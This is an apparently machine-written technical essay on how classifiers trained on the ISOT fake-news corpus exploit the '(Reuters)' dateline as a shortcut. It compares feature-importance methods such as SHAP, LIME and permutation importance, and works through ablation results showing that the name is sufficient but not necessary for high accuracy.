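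RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, usually followed the grammatical rule when the presence of "the" also predicted the label. Versions pretrained on a billion words or fewer usually relied on "the" instead. They could recognise most of the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, so they mainly lacked a preference for using them. Even RoBERTa-base often followed superficial rules in other tasks, especially rules about capital letters.

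The result shows that a model doesn't always rely on a word that predicts the label perfectly. But an article's accuracy, unlike the verb's form, isn't visible in the text and doesn't match every training label.

To find where pretrained models get their robustness, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, the dataset for exposing the word-overlap shortcut. RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%, while a BERT model without pretraining stayed at chance, 49.9%. Of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, 727 directly contradict the shortcut. As the researchers removed such pairs and others with high overlap, most pretrained models also fell nearly to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

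Pretraining thus helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some. ISOT has about 180 counterexamples to the tag and none to the outlet. In Verma's test, the pretrained model DistilBERT performed worse than a linear model on unfamiliar topics, which fits this account.

### Word pieces and truncation

BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, are transformers, a type of neural network that has no single weight for the outlet's name. A transformer splits text into word pieces, represents each as a vector, and combines the vectors over several layers. It splits a name the same way each time, so even a name in several pieces remains easy to recognise. Verma also left punctuation in DistilBERT's input but removed it from the linear models' input. A transformer given an unedited dateline could respond to the brackets and the dash as well as to the name.

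Transformers also have a maximum input length, and text beyond it is usually cut off. Verma's limit was 256 pieces, while ISOT articles average 415 words. The dateline is kept because it comes right after the headline, but details further down may be lost. Raising the limit to 512 pieces changed F1 only from 0.9993 to 0.9994. Verma had removed the agency's name for this test, so the opening must contain plenty of other cues.

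Fine-tuning normally uses the same kind of loss as logistic regression. Once a transformer classifies most articles correctly and confidently, those articles produce errors close to zero and hardly change its parameters.

### Generative classifiers

All of these models except naive Bayes are discriminative, meaning they learn P(y | x), the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the text given the label, and chooses the label under which the text is most probable. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) explains that researchers do this with a transformer by putting the label in front of the text and training the model to predict what follows. Such a model keeps learning after it has picked up the outlet's name, because it has to predict all the other words too.

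Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this protects against shortcuts. Their only text dataset was CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or Black people are correlated with the label. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of group and label a model handles worst. With the same architecture, it was 61.4% for the generative classifier and 35.7% for the discriminative one. The discriminative classifier had higher overall accuracy, 91.4% against 79.8%. Typical comments quickly stopped affecting the model's weights in discriminative training, but not in generative training.

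Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They first compared two small networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, on artificial data in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network learned a boundary close to the correct one. The generative network failed on examples where the shortcut was misleading, and irrelevant inputs reduced its performance to nearly chance. They found the same result when they compared two small transformers.

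They then planted a shortcut in SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. A language model rewrote the sentences so that up to 90% of the positive training sentences were in Gen Z slang and up to 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the test set, the styles were random. At the strongest correlation, accuracy on the worst combination of sentiment and style was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative GPT-2, another pretrained transformer. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, which can't come from the same test if the four groups are equally large, because a score of zero on one group would limit the total to 75%.

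On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues compared models of four sizes. The table gives their worst-group accuracy.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 0.381 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.448 |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 0.038 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.406 |

The zero is weak evidence of a shortcut, because that model probably hadn't learned the task at all. Its overall accuracy of 0.886 and class-weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a program would score by labeling every comment harmless if 88.6% of them were harmless.

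The results for the larger models contradict those of Li and colleagues, who also tried putting the label after the text and got 35.4%, against 61.4% with the label first. The two groups chose their final models differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues weighted both classes equally, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the larger class more weight. Equal weighting will tend to favor models that classify more comments as toxic, which could raise worst-group accuracy and lower overall accuracy.

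The dispute matters less for ISOT than it might seem, because the agency's name is the feature that agrees with the label most consistently. Li and colleagues think that generative classifiers favour such features. In their artificial data, the generative method ignored the shortcut when the core feature was reliable, but did worse than logistic regression when they made that feature noisier. Naive Bayes, a generative classifier, gives the agency's name in ISOT a log-ratio of 7.8.

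## What feature-importance scores say about the name

The log-ratio of 7.8 is a simple feature-importance score, a number that ranks a word by how much it contributes to a model's predictions. Researchers use several other scores, which can rank the same word differently in the same model. "Reuters" scores very high on all of them if it is the only feature. In a model with thousands of words, its rank depends on the formula, the other words, and sometimes whether the article contains the name.

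Verma's percentages correspond to the following article counts, rounded to whole numbers. These counts are enough to calculate each score for a classifier whose only input is whether an article contains the name.

| | Real | Fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "(Reuters)" | 21,248 | 9 | 21,257 |
| Without it | 169 | 23,472 | 23,641 |

### Scores for the whole corpus

**Coefficients.** A word's coefficient is its weight in the logistic regression. For the name alone, without a penalty, it is the difference between the log-odds of "fake" with the name and without it:

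w = ln(9.4/21,248) − ln(23,472/169) = −7.72 − 4.93 = −12.66

The size of a coefficient also depends on the scale of the feature. In the 190-term example article, the name had a scaled TF-IDF value of about 0.025. A word found in only five articles would have a value of about 0.143. If both had the same coefficient, the rare word would shift the prediction for that article almost six times as much.

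**Mutual information.** This score needs no model. The uncertainty about the label, 0.9985 bits for the whole corpus, falls to 0.0056 bits among articles with the name, 47.3% of the total, and to 0.0613 bits among the rest:

I = 0.9985 − (0.473 × 0.0056 + 0.527 × 0.0613) = 0.9985 − 0.0349 = 0.964 bits

**Gini importance.** A decision tree classifies articles by applying a series of tests, such as whether a word is present. The Gini impurity of a group of articles is the chance that two articles drawn at random from it have different labels. This equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of fake articles in the group.

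- Whole corpus: 2 × 0.523 × 0.477 = 0.4989
- Articles with the name: 2 × 0.0004 × 0.9996 = 0.0009
- Articles without it: 2 × 0.9928 × 0.0072 = 0.0142
- Average after the split: 0.473 × 0.0009 + 0.527 × 0.0142 = 0.0079

Splitting on the name thus removes 0.4910 of the initial Gini impurity of 0.4989, or 98.4%. A word's Gini importance is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, each weighted by the share of articles that reach the split. If a tree splits on the name first and continues until every group is pure, all other words together account for only the remaining 1.6%.

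**Permutation importance.** Here the researcher shuffles one feature's values among the articles and measures how much the model's performance drops. scikit-learn defines it as

i = s − (1/K) Σₖ sₖ

where s is the original score, for instance accuracy, and sₖ is the score after the k-th of K shuffles. The classifier that knows only the name has an accuracy of 0.996. After shuffling, 47.3% of the articles still carry the name, but which ones is a matter of chance, so accuracy falls to 0.477 × 0.473 + 0.523 × 0.527, or 0.501. The name's permutation importance is therefore 0.495, close to the largest drop possible for two classes of similar size.

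### Scores for a single article

Attribution methods explain one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. That value was designed for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout:

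φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In effect, SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when feature i is added, and averages this change over all possible orders.

For a linear model, if the features are independent, the formula reduces to

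φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average value. The name has an average of 0.473. In an article that contains it, the SHAP value is −12.66 × (1 − 0.473), or −6.67. In an article without it, the value is −12.66 × (0 − 0.473), or +5.99. Both count from the model's average log-odds, −1.06, so they lead back to its actual outputs of −7.72 and 4.93.

Researchers rank words across a whole dataset by averaging each word's absolute SHAP values, as *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) did with short texts about COVID-19. For a word that is either present or absent, this average is 2|w|p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts containing the word. The average for the name is 6.31.

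LIME approximates the model near one article with a simpler, linear one. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe its default procedure:

1. Choose at random how many of the article's distinct words to delete, and which ones. Every occurrence of a chosen word goes.
2. Repeat this 5,000 times and record the model's prediction for each altered text.
3. Give more weight to texts that have lost few words. A text with half its words left counts about half as much as the original.
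4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present. Its coefficients are the LIME scores.

For a Reuters story, the classifier that uses only the name gives a probability of "fake" of 0.0004 whenever the name remains after LIME's deletions and 0.993 whenever it doesn't. LIME therefore gives the name a score of about −0.99 and every other word a score of zero. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a linear model, LIME's score for a word is approximately its coefficient times its TF-IDF value in the article. They also found that the weighting in the third step can greatly affect the scores. In one of their examples, changing it reversed the sign of the score for the word "came".

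Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, starts from a baseline x′, often an empty text, and moves in small steps to the actual article x. It adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

When the baseline is empty and the name is the only feature, its importance score equals the whole change in probability from adding it to an article, again about −0.99.

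### Why the rankings disagree

The table shows the scores for the name and for the two invented agency words from the comparison of naive Bayes and logistic regression. The common word appears in 60% of real articles and 30% of fake ones, and the rare word appears in 2% of real articles and no fake ones. Each word is the only feature in its own classifier. The rare word's coefficient and SHAP value are again calculated with one extra article added to each count.

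| Score | "(Reuters)" | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −12.66 | −1.25 | −6.17 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.964 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| Share of Gini impurity removed | 98.4% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Permutation importance | 0.495 | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 6.31 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The name comes first in every row because it is common and almost perfectly predictive. The rare word's coefficient is about five times as large as the common word's, but the rare word ranks last by every other score because it affects so few articles. An outlet's name that occurs in 2% of a corpus would score like the rare word. Unusually, nearly half of the articles in ISOT contain "Reuters", and p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half.

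The ranking becomes less predictable when several features carry the same information. Suppose the name and nine other words occurred in exactly the same articles. (Vocabularies with word pairs partly resemble this, since they contain "washington reuters" as well as "reuters".) A logistic regression could give the name a coefficient of −12.66 or give each of the ten words −1.27, with identical predictions. The penalty on squared weights is about 80 in the first case and 8 in the second, so training spreads the coefficient evenly. The name then has a tenth of its former coefficient, although the model relies as much as before on wording that the agency's articles share. A penalty on absolute weights would be the same for both solutions, so it wouldn't favor spreading the coefficient.

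Permutation importance can drop to zero for a similar reason. For example, the name might add −2 to the log-odds of "fake", while many other words together add −3 in every Reuters story and +3 in every fake article. If shuffling removes the name from a Reuters story, the sum rises from −5 to −3, and the classifier still labels it real. If a fake article receives the name, the sum falls from 3 to 1, and the label stays "fake". Accuracy doesn't change, so the importance is zero, even if no other word has such a large coefficient. A score that takes confidence into account would change, because the fake article's predicted probability of being fake drops from 0.95 to 0.73.

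scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* demonstrates the effect with medical data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, diagnosed breast cancer with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any one feature lowered accuracy by at most 0.012. Read naively, the scores would mean that the model used nothing. When the developers grouped the correlated features, kept one from each group and trained a new forest, accuracy was still 97%. For a news classifier, the equivalent would be to shuffle the name together with the words that accompany it.

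In a random forest, the name's Gini importance also depends on chance. At each split, scikit-learn's version considers only a random subset of the features, equal in size to the square root of the total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 terms, that is 223 terms, so the probability that a tree can use the name for its first split is 0.45%. In a forest of 100 trees, the probability that at least one can is 36%. With 5,000 terms, it is 76%. The other trees may still use the name further down, but those splits separate fewer articles, so the reduction in impurity counts for less. A single tree that considers every word would give the name almost all the importance, while a forest trained on the same articles may spread it over dozens of words.

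Shapley values share credit in another way. Suppose a network outputs 1 for "real" if an article contains either the agency's name or a typical dateline dash, and 0 otherwise. In an article with both, whichever SHAP reveals first gets the full credit of 1 and the other gets nothing, so on average each receives one half. Deleting either one alone would leave the output at 1, so a test based on single deletions would score both at zero.

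### Articles without the name

More than half of the articles in ISOT lack the agency's name, and 99.3% of those are fake. A classifier that has learned the name therefore treats its absence as strong evidence that an article is fake. Depending on the method, an explanation of such a prediction may or may not mention the name.

SHAP for a linear model does give the missing name a score. A value of +5.99 for a fake article means that the name's absence makes "fake" much more likely than it is for the average article. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, in SHAP's documentation, likewise notes that a word missing from a film review, such as "bad", is often as important to the prediction as the words the review contains.

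LIME only deletes words from an article, so it never tests the effect of adding the name to an article that lacks it. The classifier whose only feature is the name gives all 5,000 altered versions of a fake article the same probability, 0.993. Every word therefore scores zero, and the linear model's constant accounts for the entire prediction. If the classifier had a larger vocabulary, LIME would list other words, and a reader could easily mistake them for the full explanation. The name would top the list for a Reuters story and be missing from the one for a hoax, although its presence or absence influenced both predictions.

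Unlike LIME, SHAP can give credit to a name that is absent from the text. Lundberg and Lee require that a missing feature receive no credit, a property they call missingness, but by "missing" they mean that the feature's value is unknown. A word count of zero is a known value, which the linear formula compares with the average. For text, LIME treats a missing feature and a count of zero as the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general rule that a feature gets no credit if its value equals the baseline. An absent name therefore gets credit if the baseline is the average word counts, but not if it is an empty text.

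SHAP loses this advantage when researchers apply it to neural networks in the usual way. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a guide to shapiq, another program for computing Shapley values, treats each word of the input as a player and replaces hidden words with a mask. A name that isn't in the input therefore can't receive a score.

*Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* compared SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on ISOT itself, with all three limited here to words in the article. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski trained a convolutional network, which detects short word sequences, and an LSTM, which processes the text in order. At least some of the articles still contained the agency's name, since one published example includes the note that Reuters has not edited Donald Trump's tweets.

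They judged the explanations by blanking out the highest-ranked words one at a time until the prediction changed. This took about five words on average for the convolutional network and between nine and ten for the LSTM, with little difference between the explanation methods. A network that relied on the name alone would change its prediction for a Reuters story after one deletion, so both networks probably used other cues too. But the averages combine real and fake articles, and deleting words can't test how much the absence of a name contributes to a fake article's score.

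An empty or masked text isn't necessarily neutral either. In *SHAP in Fake News Detection*, Guettl (2023) applied SHAP to a BERT model that classified headlines with 98% accuracy. Two of the five sample headlines in the thesis end in "the new york times", and both are labeled "reliable". In one of them, about wines under $20, the words "new", "york" and "times" have SHAP values between −0.001 and −0.004. The values of all the words in that headline add up to only 0.07, while the starting value, which is the model's output for the masked headline, is 10.31. Because masking the headline barely changed the output, SHAP had little difference to divide among the words, and the small values are poor evidence that the model doesn't use the newspaper's name.

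### Two comparisons on other news corpora

In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (BNAIC 2022), Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers tested SHAP against a model whose workings they could inspect. They used NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources, in which each article has the reliability label of its source. They trained a logistic regression on single words, word pairs and word triples from a balanced sample, and it reached 83.75% accuracy on a random split. They then ranked the model's features by coefficient and by mean absolute SHAP value.

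The two rankings had little in common. Of the 17 most important features in each, ten were the same, and this was the best agreement at any length. Of the top 50, only 18 were the same. Nearly all the outlet names were among the features that SHAP left out:

| Feature | Rank by coefficient | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| tass | 3 | 30 |
| ap | 7 | below 50 |
| natural news | 9 | below 50 |
| cnsnews | 23 | below 50 |
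| breitbart | 30 | below 50 |
| msnbc | 41 | below 50 |
| cnn | 43 | below 50 |
| rt | 46 | below 50 |

Most of the features that only SHAP placed in the top 50 were function words such as "in", "it" and "has". One was "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues treated the coefficients as the standard and concluded that SHAP might be unsuitable for text, because it had not revealed a bias towards particular sources that they knew the model had.

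The formula for linear models offers a less damning explanation. A mean SHAP value combines a word's coefficient with how much its value varies between articles. If the features record only whether a word is present, a word that occurs in 1% of articles needs a coefficient about 25 times as large as one that occurs in half of them to get the same score. With 260 sources in the collection, most outlet names probably occur in few articles, while "the" occurs in nearly all of them, in varying amounts. Guettl also points out that averages for text are low because each text contains only a fraction of the vocabulary. The coefficients are more useful for finding source names, because they measure how strongly a name would affect the model's output, while SHAP averages measure how much it contributes across the corpus.

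A word's SHAP value in a linear model, w(x − E[x]), changes sign depending on whether the word is more or less frequent in the article than average, as it does for "Reuters" in ISOT. The absence effect, rather than an error, could therefore explain Bašić and colleagues' second reason for distrusting SHAP. The same word sometimes appeared as the strongest evidence for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, which they considered impossible in a linear model.

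A second comparison, by Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, applied LIME and integrated gradients to BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. They trained four models on two collections of real and fake news in Portuguese, with and without very common words, and obtained 312 explanations. For one real article that the model had classified correctly, integrated gradients scored UOL, the name of a large Brazilian news portal, strongly towards "real" and Lupa, a fact-checking agency, towards "fake". LIME instead scored Lupa towards "real". The paper's discussion of the LIME scores doesn't mention UOL.

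Vicentini and colleagues tested whether LIME or integrated gradients was closer to the truth by deleting up to five of the highest-ranked words from each sample article. With LIME's ranking, the average confidence of one model, which had been 99.5% accurate on the original test set, fell from 0.97 after three deletions to 0.50 after four. The other three models' confidence hardly changed, and with the ranking from integrated gradients, all four stayed confident. Vicentini and colleagues concluded that LIME was somewhat more accurate and that the models mostly relied on the text as a whole. One would also expect this result if many words carried the same information, as in the example of the shuffled name. The test covered only about 40 articles per model, so it is weak evidence for preferring either method in general.

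### From a high rank to a conclusion

Feature-importance rankings can help reveal a source-name shortcut, as a student project shows. In *Detecting Fake News*, Loyd (2021) trained several models on the Kaggle version of ISOT and tested them on articles a month newer than the training data. Accuracy was suspiciously high, even with little training data, and stayed high over time. "Reuters" was the most important feature in most of the models. Loyd counted how often the name occurred in each class and traced the imbalance to Ahmed's choice of a single agency. Loyd then removed the name and repeated the process three times as other signs of Reuters formatting appeared in the rankings. The final model was 91% accurate, but Loyd advised against using it without testing it on other sources.

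The high accuracy raised the suspicion, and the ranking could reveal the cause because the name was still in the text. *Fake news detection*, another project on the same articles, deleted "reuters" before training, and "said" then topped the SHAP ranking. A ranking covers only the words that remain, so a list without outlet names doesn't rule out that the model recognises the outlet.

A top rank is good evidence that a model relies on a word, at least on articles like those used to calculate the score. It doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose without the word, because other words may replace it. It also doesn't show that the word is a sign of true news. If Ahmed had taken the real articles from the Associated Press, "AP" would have the high scores, and Reuters would be just as reliable as it is now. This is especially clear with mutual information, which is calculated only from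 the counts of articles in each class.

Researchers can nevertheless mistake a property of the labels for a discovery about news. *Fake News Theories* (2026) trained a model on ten features derived from theories about misinformation and tested it on ReCOVery, a COVID-19 news dataset. Source credibility had by far the highest SHAP values, which the paper presents as consistent with earlier research on the importance of sources in judging news. But ReCOVery labels each article with its publisher's credibility rating, so a feature that measures publisher credibility will predict the labels well whether or not the individual articles are true.

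## How much accuracy the name accounts for

Researchers can directly measure how well a model does with the outlet's name alone and how well it does without it, neither of which a high importance score shows. On ISOT, the name alone is enough to classify 99.6% of the articles correctly, yet a model trained without it loses only half a point of F1.

### The one-word rule

The simplest classifier for ISOT labels an article real if it contains "(Reuters)" and fake if it doesn't. Its confusion matrix, a table comparing its labels with the correct ones, follows from the article counts derived earlier from Verma's percentages.

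| | Rule gives "fake" | Rule gives "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 23,472 | 9 |
| Real articles | 169 | 21,248 |

- Accuracy: (23,472 + 21,248) / 44,898 = 0.9960
- Precision: 23,472 / (23,472 + 169) = 0.9929
- Recall: 23,472 / (23,472 + 9) = 0.9996
- F1: 0.9962

Verma's logistic regression, which could use up to 50,000 features, had an F1 of 0.9935 on the uncleaned articles, or about 61 errors in a test set of 8,978. At its overall error rate, the one-word rule would make about 36 errors on the same number of articles.

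The comparison is not quite fair because the rule's figures come from the whole corpus, while the logistic regression's come from articles outside its training set. This probably matters little, since the rule has no weights to fit. The counts come from rounded percentages, but rounding could change them by only an article or two in each class.

The brackets matter more. Verma's cleaning removes punctuation, so the logistic regression receives "reuters" rather than "(Reuters)", and a fake article that cites a Reuters report also contains that word. In *The underlying data set is flawed*, a short note on Hugging Face, OliP reports that a rule based on the bare word is 99% accurate.

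The logistic regression could have reproduced the rule, but the penalty on large weights and the scaling for article length kept it from weighting the name so heavily. Other linear models come closer to the rule's accuracy. A blog post, *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, describes one that reached 0.9980 on 1,993 ISOT articles, or about four errors. The rule would make about eight errors on that many articles, and the difference could easily be chance.

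### Removing the name and the duplicates

For the audit, Verma kept the type of model fixed and changed its input data to target three kinds of leakage: the subject and date columns, the source name, and duplicate articles.

Verma removed the name by deleting the opening dateline and every other mention of the agency in both classes. The program removed duplicates by keeping one copy of each cleaned text before dividing the articles into training and test sets. It then trained a new logistic regression on each version of the corpus.

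Verma also ran the whole procedure with shuffled labels to check that the program itself leaked nothing, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.497. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Input | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Subject label only | 1.0000 | +0.65 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 | |
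| Without the source name | 0.9886 | −0.49 |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 | −0.70 |
| Without either | 0.9814 | −1.21 |

The classifier in the first row received none of the article text. Its vocabulary had nine entries, all taken from the eight subject labels, and it made no errors. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* reports the same score for a model that used only subjects and dates. If a study includes the subject among its inputs, its score is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything from the text.

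Removing duplicate articles lowers the test score slightly more than removing the outlet name does. Without de-duplication, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appeared word for word in the training set. A model trained and tested without duplicates still scores 0.9865, so it would probably have classified most of the repeated articles correctly without having seen them. Verma's conclusion that roughly a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text therefore seems too strong.

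These duplicates are easy to miss. Matt H., in *Fake News and Dirty Data*, a data analyst's account of cleaning the same corpus, found 5,793 articles that repeated both the title and the text of another. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* counts only 211 exact duplicates, probably because its author compared all the columns and many fake stories appear under more than one subject or date. Verma's count is a minimum, since the program didn't look for lightly edited copies.

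Removing the name lowers F1 by 0.49 points with the duplicates included and by 0.51 points without them, from 0.9865 to 0.9814. The table therefore shows that the duplicates do not hide the name's real contribution, even though a model doesn't need the name to recognise an article it has memorised.

Because F1 is so close to its maximum, a drop of half a point means a large relative increase in errors. On the uncleaned corpus, removing the name raises the number of errors from about 61 to about 107, an increase of three quarters. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each figure comes from a single split. When Verma retrained on five different splits of the cleaned articles, the logistic regression's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

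The choice of model affects accuracy more than the name does. On the fully cleaned articles, where logistic regression scored 0.9814, Verma also tested a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap. It scored 0.9901, and DistilBERT scored 0.9993. Even without the name, DistilBERT did better than the one-word rule that relies on it. *SoK* (2023), a Princeton survey with replications, also found only a small drop for a different neural network, from 0.995 to 0.987 on a scrubbed version of ISOT.

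### Sufficient but not necessary

These results are compatible because they measure two different things. A cue is sufficient if a classifier does well using only that cue, and necessary if the classifier does badly without it. On ISOT, the name is sufficient but not necessary, because a classifier can also do well using only the rest of the text.

For F1, the two quantities are

sufficiency = F1(name alone) = 0.9962

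necessity = F1(all words) − F1(all words except the name) = 0.9935 − 0.9886 = 0.0049

A program that labels every ISOT article as fake has an F1 of 0.687. Adding the name first raises the score by 0.309, while adding the name after all the other words raises it by 0.005. A Shapley value would average the two orders, crediting the name with 0.157 and all the other words together with 0.150. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that either alone would do about as well as both together.

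Mutual information shows how far the two overlap. The name alone gives 0.964 bits of information about the label. A model without the name still gets all but about 1.2% of the test articles right, which limits how much uncertainty the other words can leave. By a result called Fano's inequality, a classifier with error rate e leaves at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of uncertainty about a label with two values. For e = 0.012, this is 0.094 bits. Someone who already had the other words could therefore learn at most 0.094 bits from the name. The remaining 0.87 bits, about nine tenths of what the name conveys, are also in the rest of the text.

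### A fixed model and a retrained one

Sufficiency and necessity can also describe the role of a single word in one prediction. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies the terms this way to hate speech detection. A word is necessary for a prediction if changing the word in similar texts usually changes the prediction, and sufficient if putting it into similar texts that lack it usually produces the prediction.

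These definitions apply to a model that has finished training, whereas Verma trained a new model after each change, and the two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a trained model starts from log-odds of +2 for "fake", the name adds −5, and the other words in a Reuters story add −1. The sum is −4, so the model labels the story real. Deleting the name leaves +1, which changes the label to fake, so the name is necessary for this model's prediction.

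A model trained without the name would give the other words larger weights, because the name would no longer account for most of the errors early in training. Those words might now add −5, which gives a sum of −3 and the correct label. The task can therefore be done without the name, even though the first model needed it. Verma's half point is the accuracy lost when a model is trained without the name and can learn to use other words instead. A model trained on the original articles and then given Reuters stories without the name could do much worse.

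*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) sets a stricter standard for necessity. A set of features is sufficient if fixing only those features keeps the model's average output within a small margin ε of the original prediction. It is necessary if averaging over those features brings the output within ε of the baseline, which is the model's average output when no features are fixed. If this standard is applied loosely to the whole corpus, removing a necessary name would lower F1 to about 0.687. Removing the name lowers it only to 0.9886, so the name is far from necessary in this sense. Only the name and its substitutes together would meet the standard.

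Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe a feature's effect on the true label, not on a classifier's output. The outlet name is neither in that sense, because it has no effect on the true label. It is a shortcut because it is still highly sufficient for the benchmark score.

### House style as the remaining signal

The substitutes could be a few other giveaway words or a difference that runs through the whole text. To find out which, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights in the cleaned model, removed the top-ranked words and every word pair containing them from the vocabulary, and trained again.

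| Words removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Removing a thousand words lowers accuracy by 5.5 points and roughly quadruples the number of errors, but the model is still far better than guessing. It still has many words to use, since more than 30,000 single words are common enough for Verma's feature set.

The method resembles a technique for checking whether two texts have the same author. Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, trained models to tell two sets of texts apart, repeatedly removed the most useful features, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. According to *Evaluating Unmasking for Cross-Genre Authorship Verification*, accuracy drops suddenly for two works by one author, which tend to differ in only a few features, and more gradually for works by different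 authors, which differ in many more. By that standard, the two classes in ISOT look like the work of different authors.

The parallel has limits. Koppel and colleagues compared each new curve with curves for pairs whose authorship they knew, and Verma has no such reference. A curve for a model that separates two reliable agencies would help, for instance. Verma also ranked the words only once. Ranking them again after each round would probably have found the substitutes sooner and lowered the score faster. A gentle decline could also come from differences in topic as well as in style.

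Many of the first twenty words that Verma removed reflect the publishers' house style. They include "said" and the names of four weekdays, which Reuters uses to attribute statements and date events. "Watch", "video", "getty", "featured" and "image" come from the websites' embedded videos and picture credits. Others, such as "obama", "hillary" and "minister", relate more to what each side covers, and "just" and "like" may reflect a more informal tone. House style therefore accounts for a large part of the remaining signal, but probably not all of it.

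Some of these words already had large weights alongside the name. In the uncleaned text that *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* used, "reuters" had a weight of −17.4, "image" 12.4, "getty" 10.8 and "said" −9.9. Negative weights indicate real articles.

Headlines contain another part of the signal. A model given only the headlines scored 0.9265, and one given only the body text scored 0.9772. How Verma turned words into numbers made little difference. Nine versions with different vocabularies and weighting formulas scored between 0.9773 and 0.9835, and the best used just 5,000 terms.

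The signal is also quick to learn:

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.6802 |
| 271 | 0.8704 |
| 543 | 0.9334 |
| 1,358 | 0.9370 |
| 2,717 | 0.9579 |
| 6,794 | 0.9714 |
| 13,588 | 0.9765 |
| 27,177 | 0.9814 |

Trained on 135 articles, the model is hardly better than a program that labels every test article fake, which would score 0.631. Trained on 543, it reaches 95% of its final F1. If Verma's minimum of five training articles per term also applied to the small samples, the model trained on 543 articles could use only terms that appear in at least about 1% of them, so its cues would have to be common.

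Verma takes the curve as a sign that the task needs no real inference, since accuracy on tasks that do need it doesn't usually level off after a few hundred examples. But the curve hasn't quite levelled off by then. Training on fifty times as many articles removes about three quarters of the remaining errors. The early scores show that most articles are easy to classify, but a minority take more data.

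### Two independent attempts at cleaning

Matt H. went further than Verma in removing obvious cues. Besides datelines and duplicates, the cleaning removed the phrase "Featured image via", 95 real articles that consisted only of Donald Trump's tweets, and some hand-picked words such as "via". It also reduced words to their basic forms, so "said" and "says" both became "say". A logistic regression kept 131 of the roughly 1,100 words that were at least twice as common in one class as in the other, and it was about 93% accurate.

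The five words that most strongly indicated a fake article were "gop", "hill", "watch", "know" and "like", and the five for a real article were "say", "minister", "trade", "lead" and "representative". When Matt H. kept only "say", "minister", "gop", "hill" and "watch" and set every other word to zero, the model still classified about three-quarters of the articles correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing "real". "Said" occurs almost 100,000 times in the real articles (4.7 times per article) and about 25,000 times in the fake ones (1.4 times per article).

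The 93% may be slightly too high, because Matt H. chose the 1,100 words using all the articles, including those later used to test the model. It is lower than Verma's figures partly because the model used far fewer words, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from better cleaning.

After removing the name and then Reuters formatting in three more rounds, Loyd reported 91% accuracy. The model was right about 90% of the real articles and 98% of the fake ones, so the 91% overall implies that about seven in eight test articles were real. Labeling every article real would have scored about 88%. The average over the two classes, 94%, is a better measure, and it suggests that the repeated deletions left most of the signal in place.

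### What the small loss means for the benchmark

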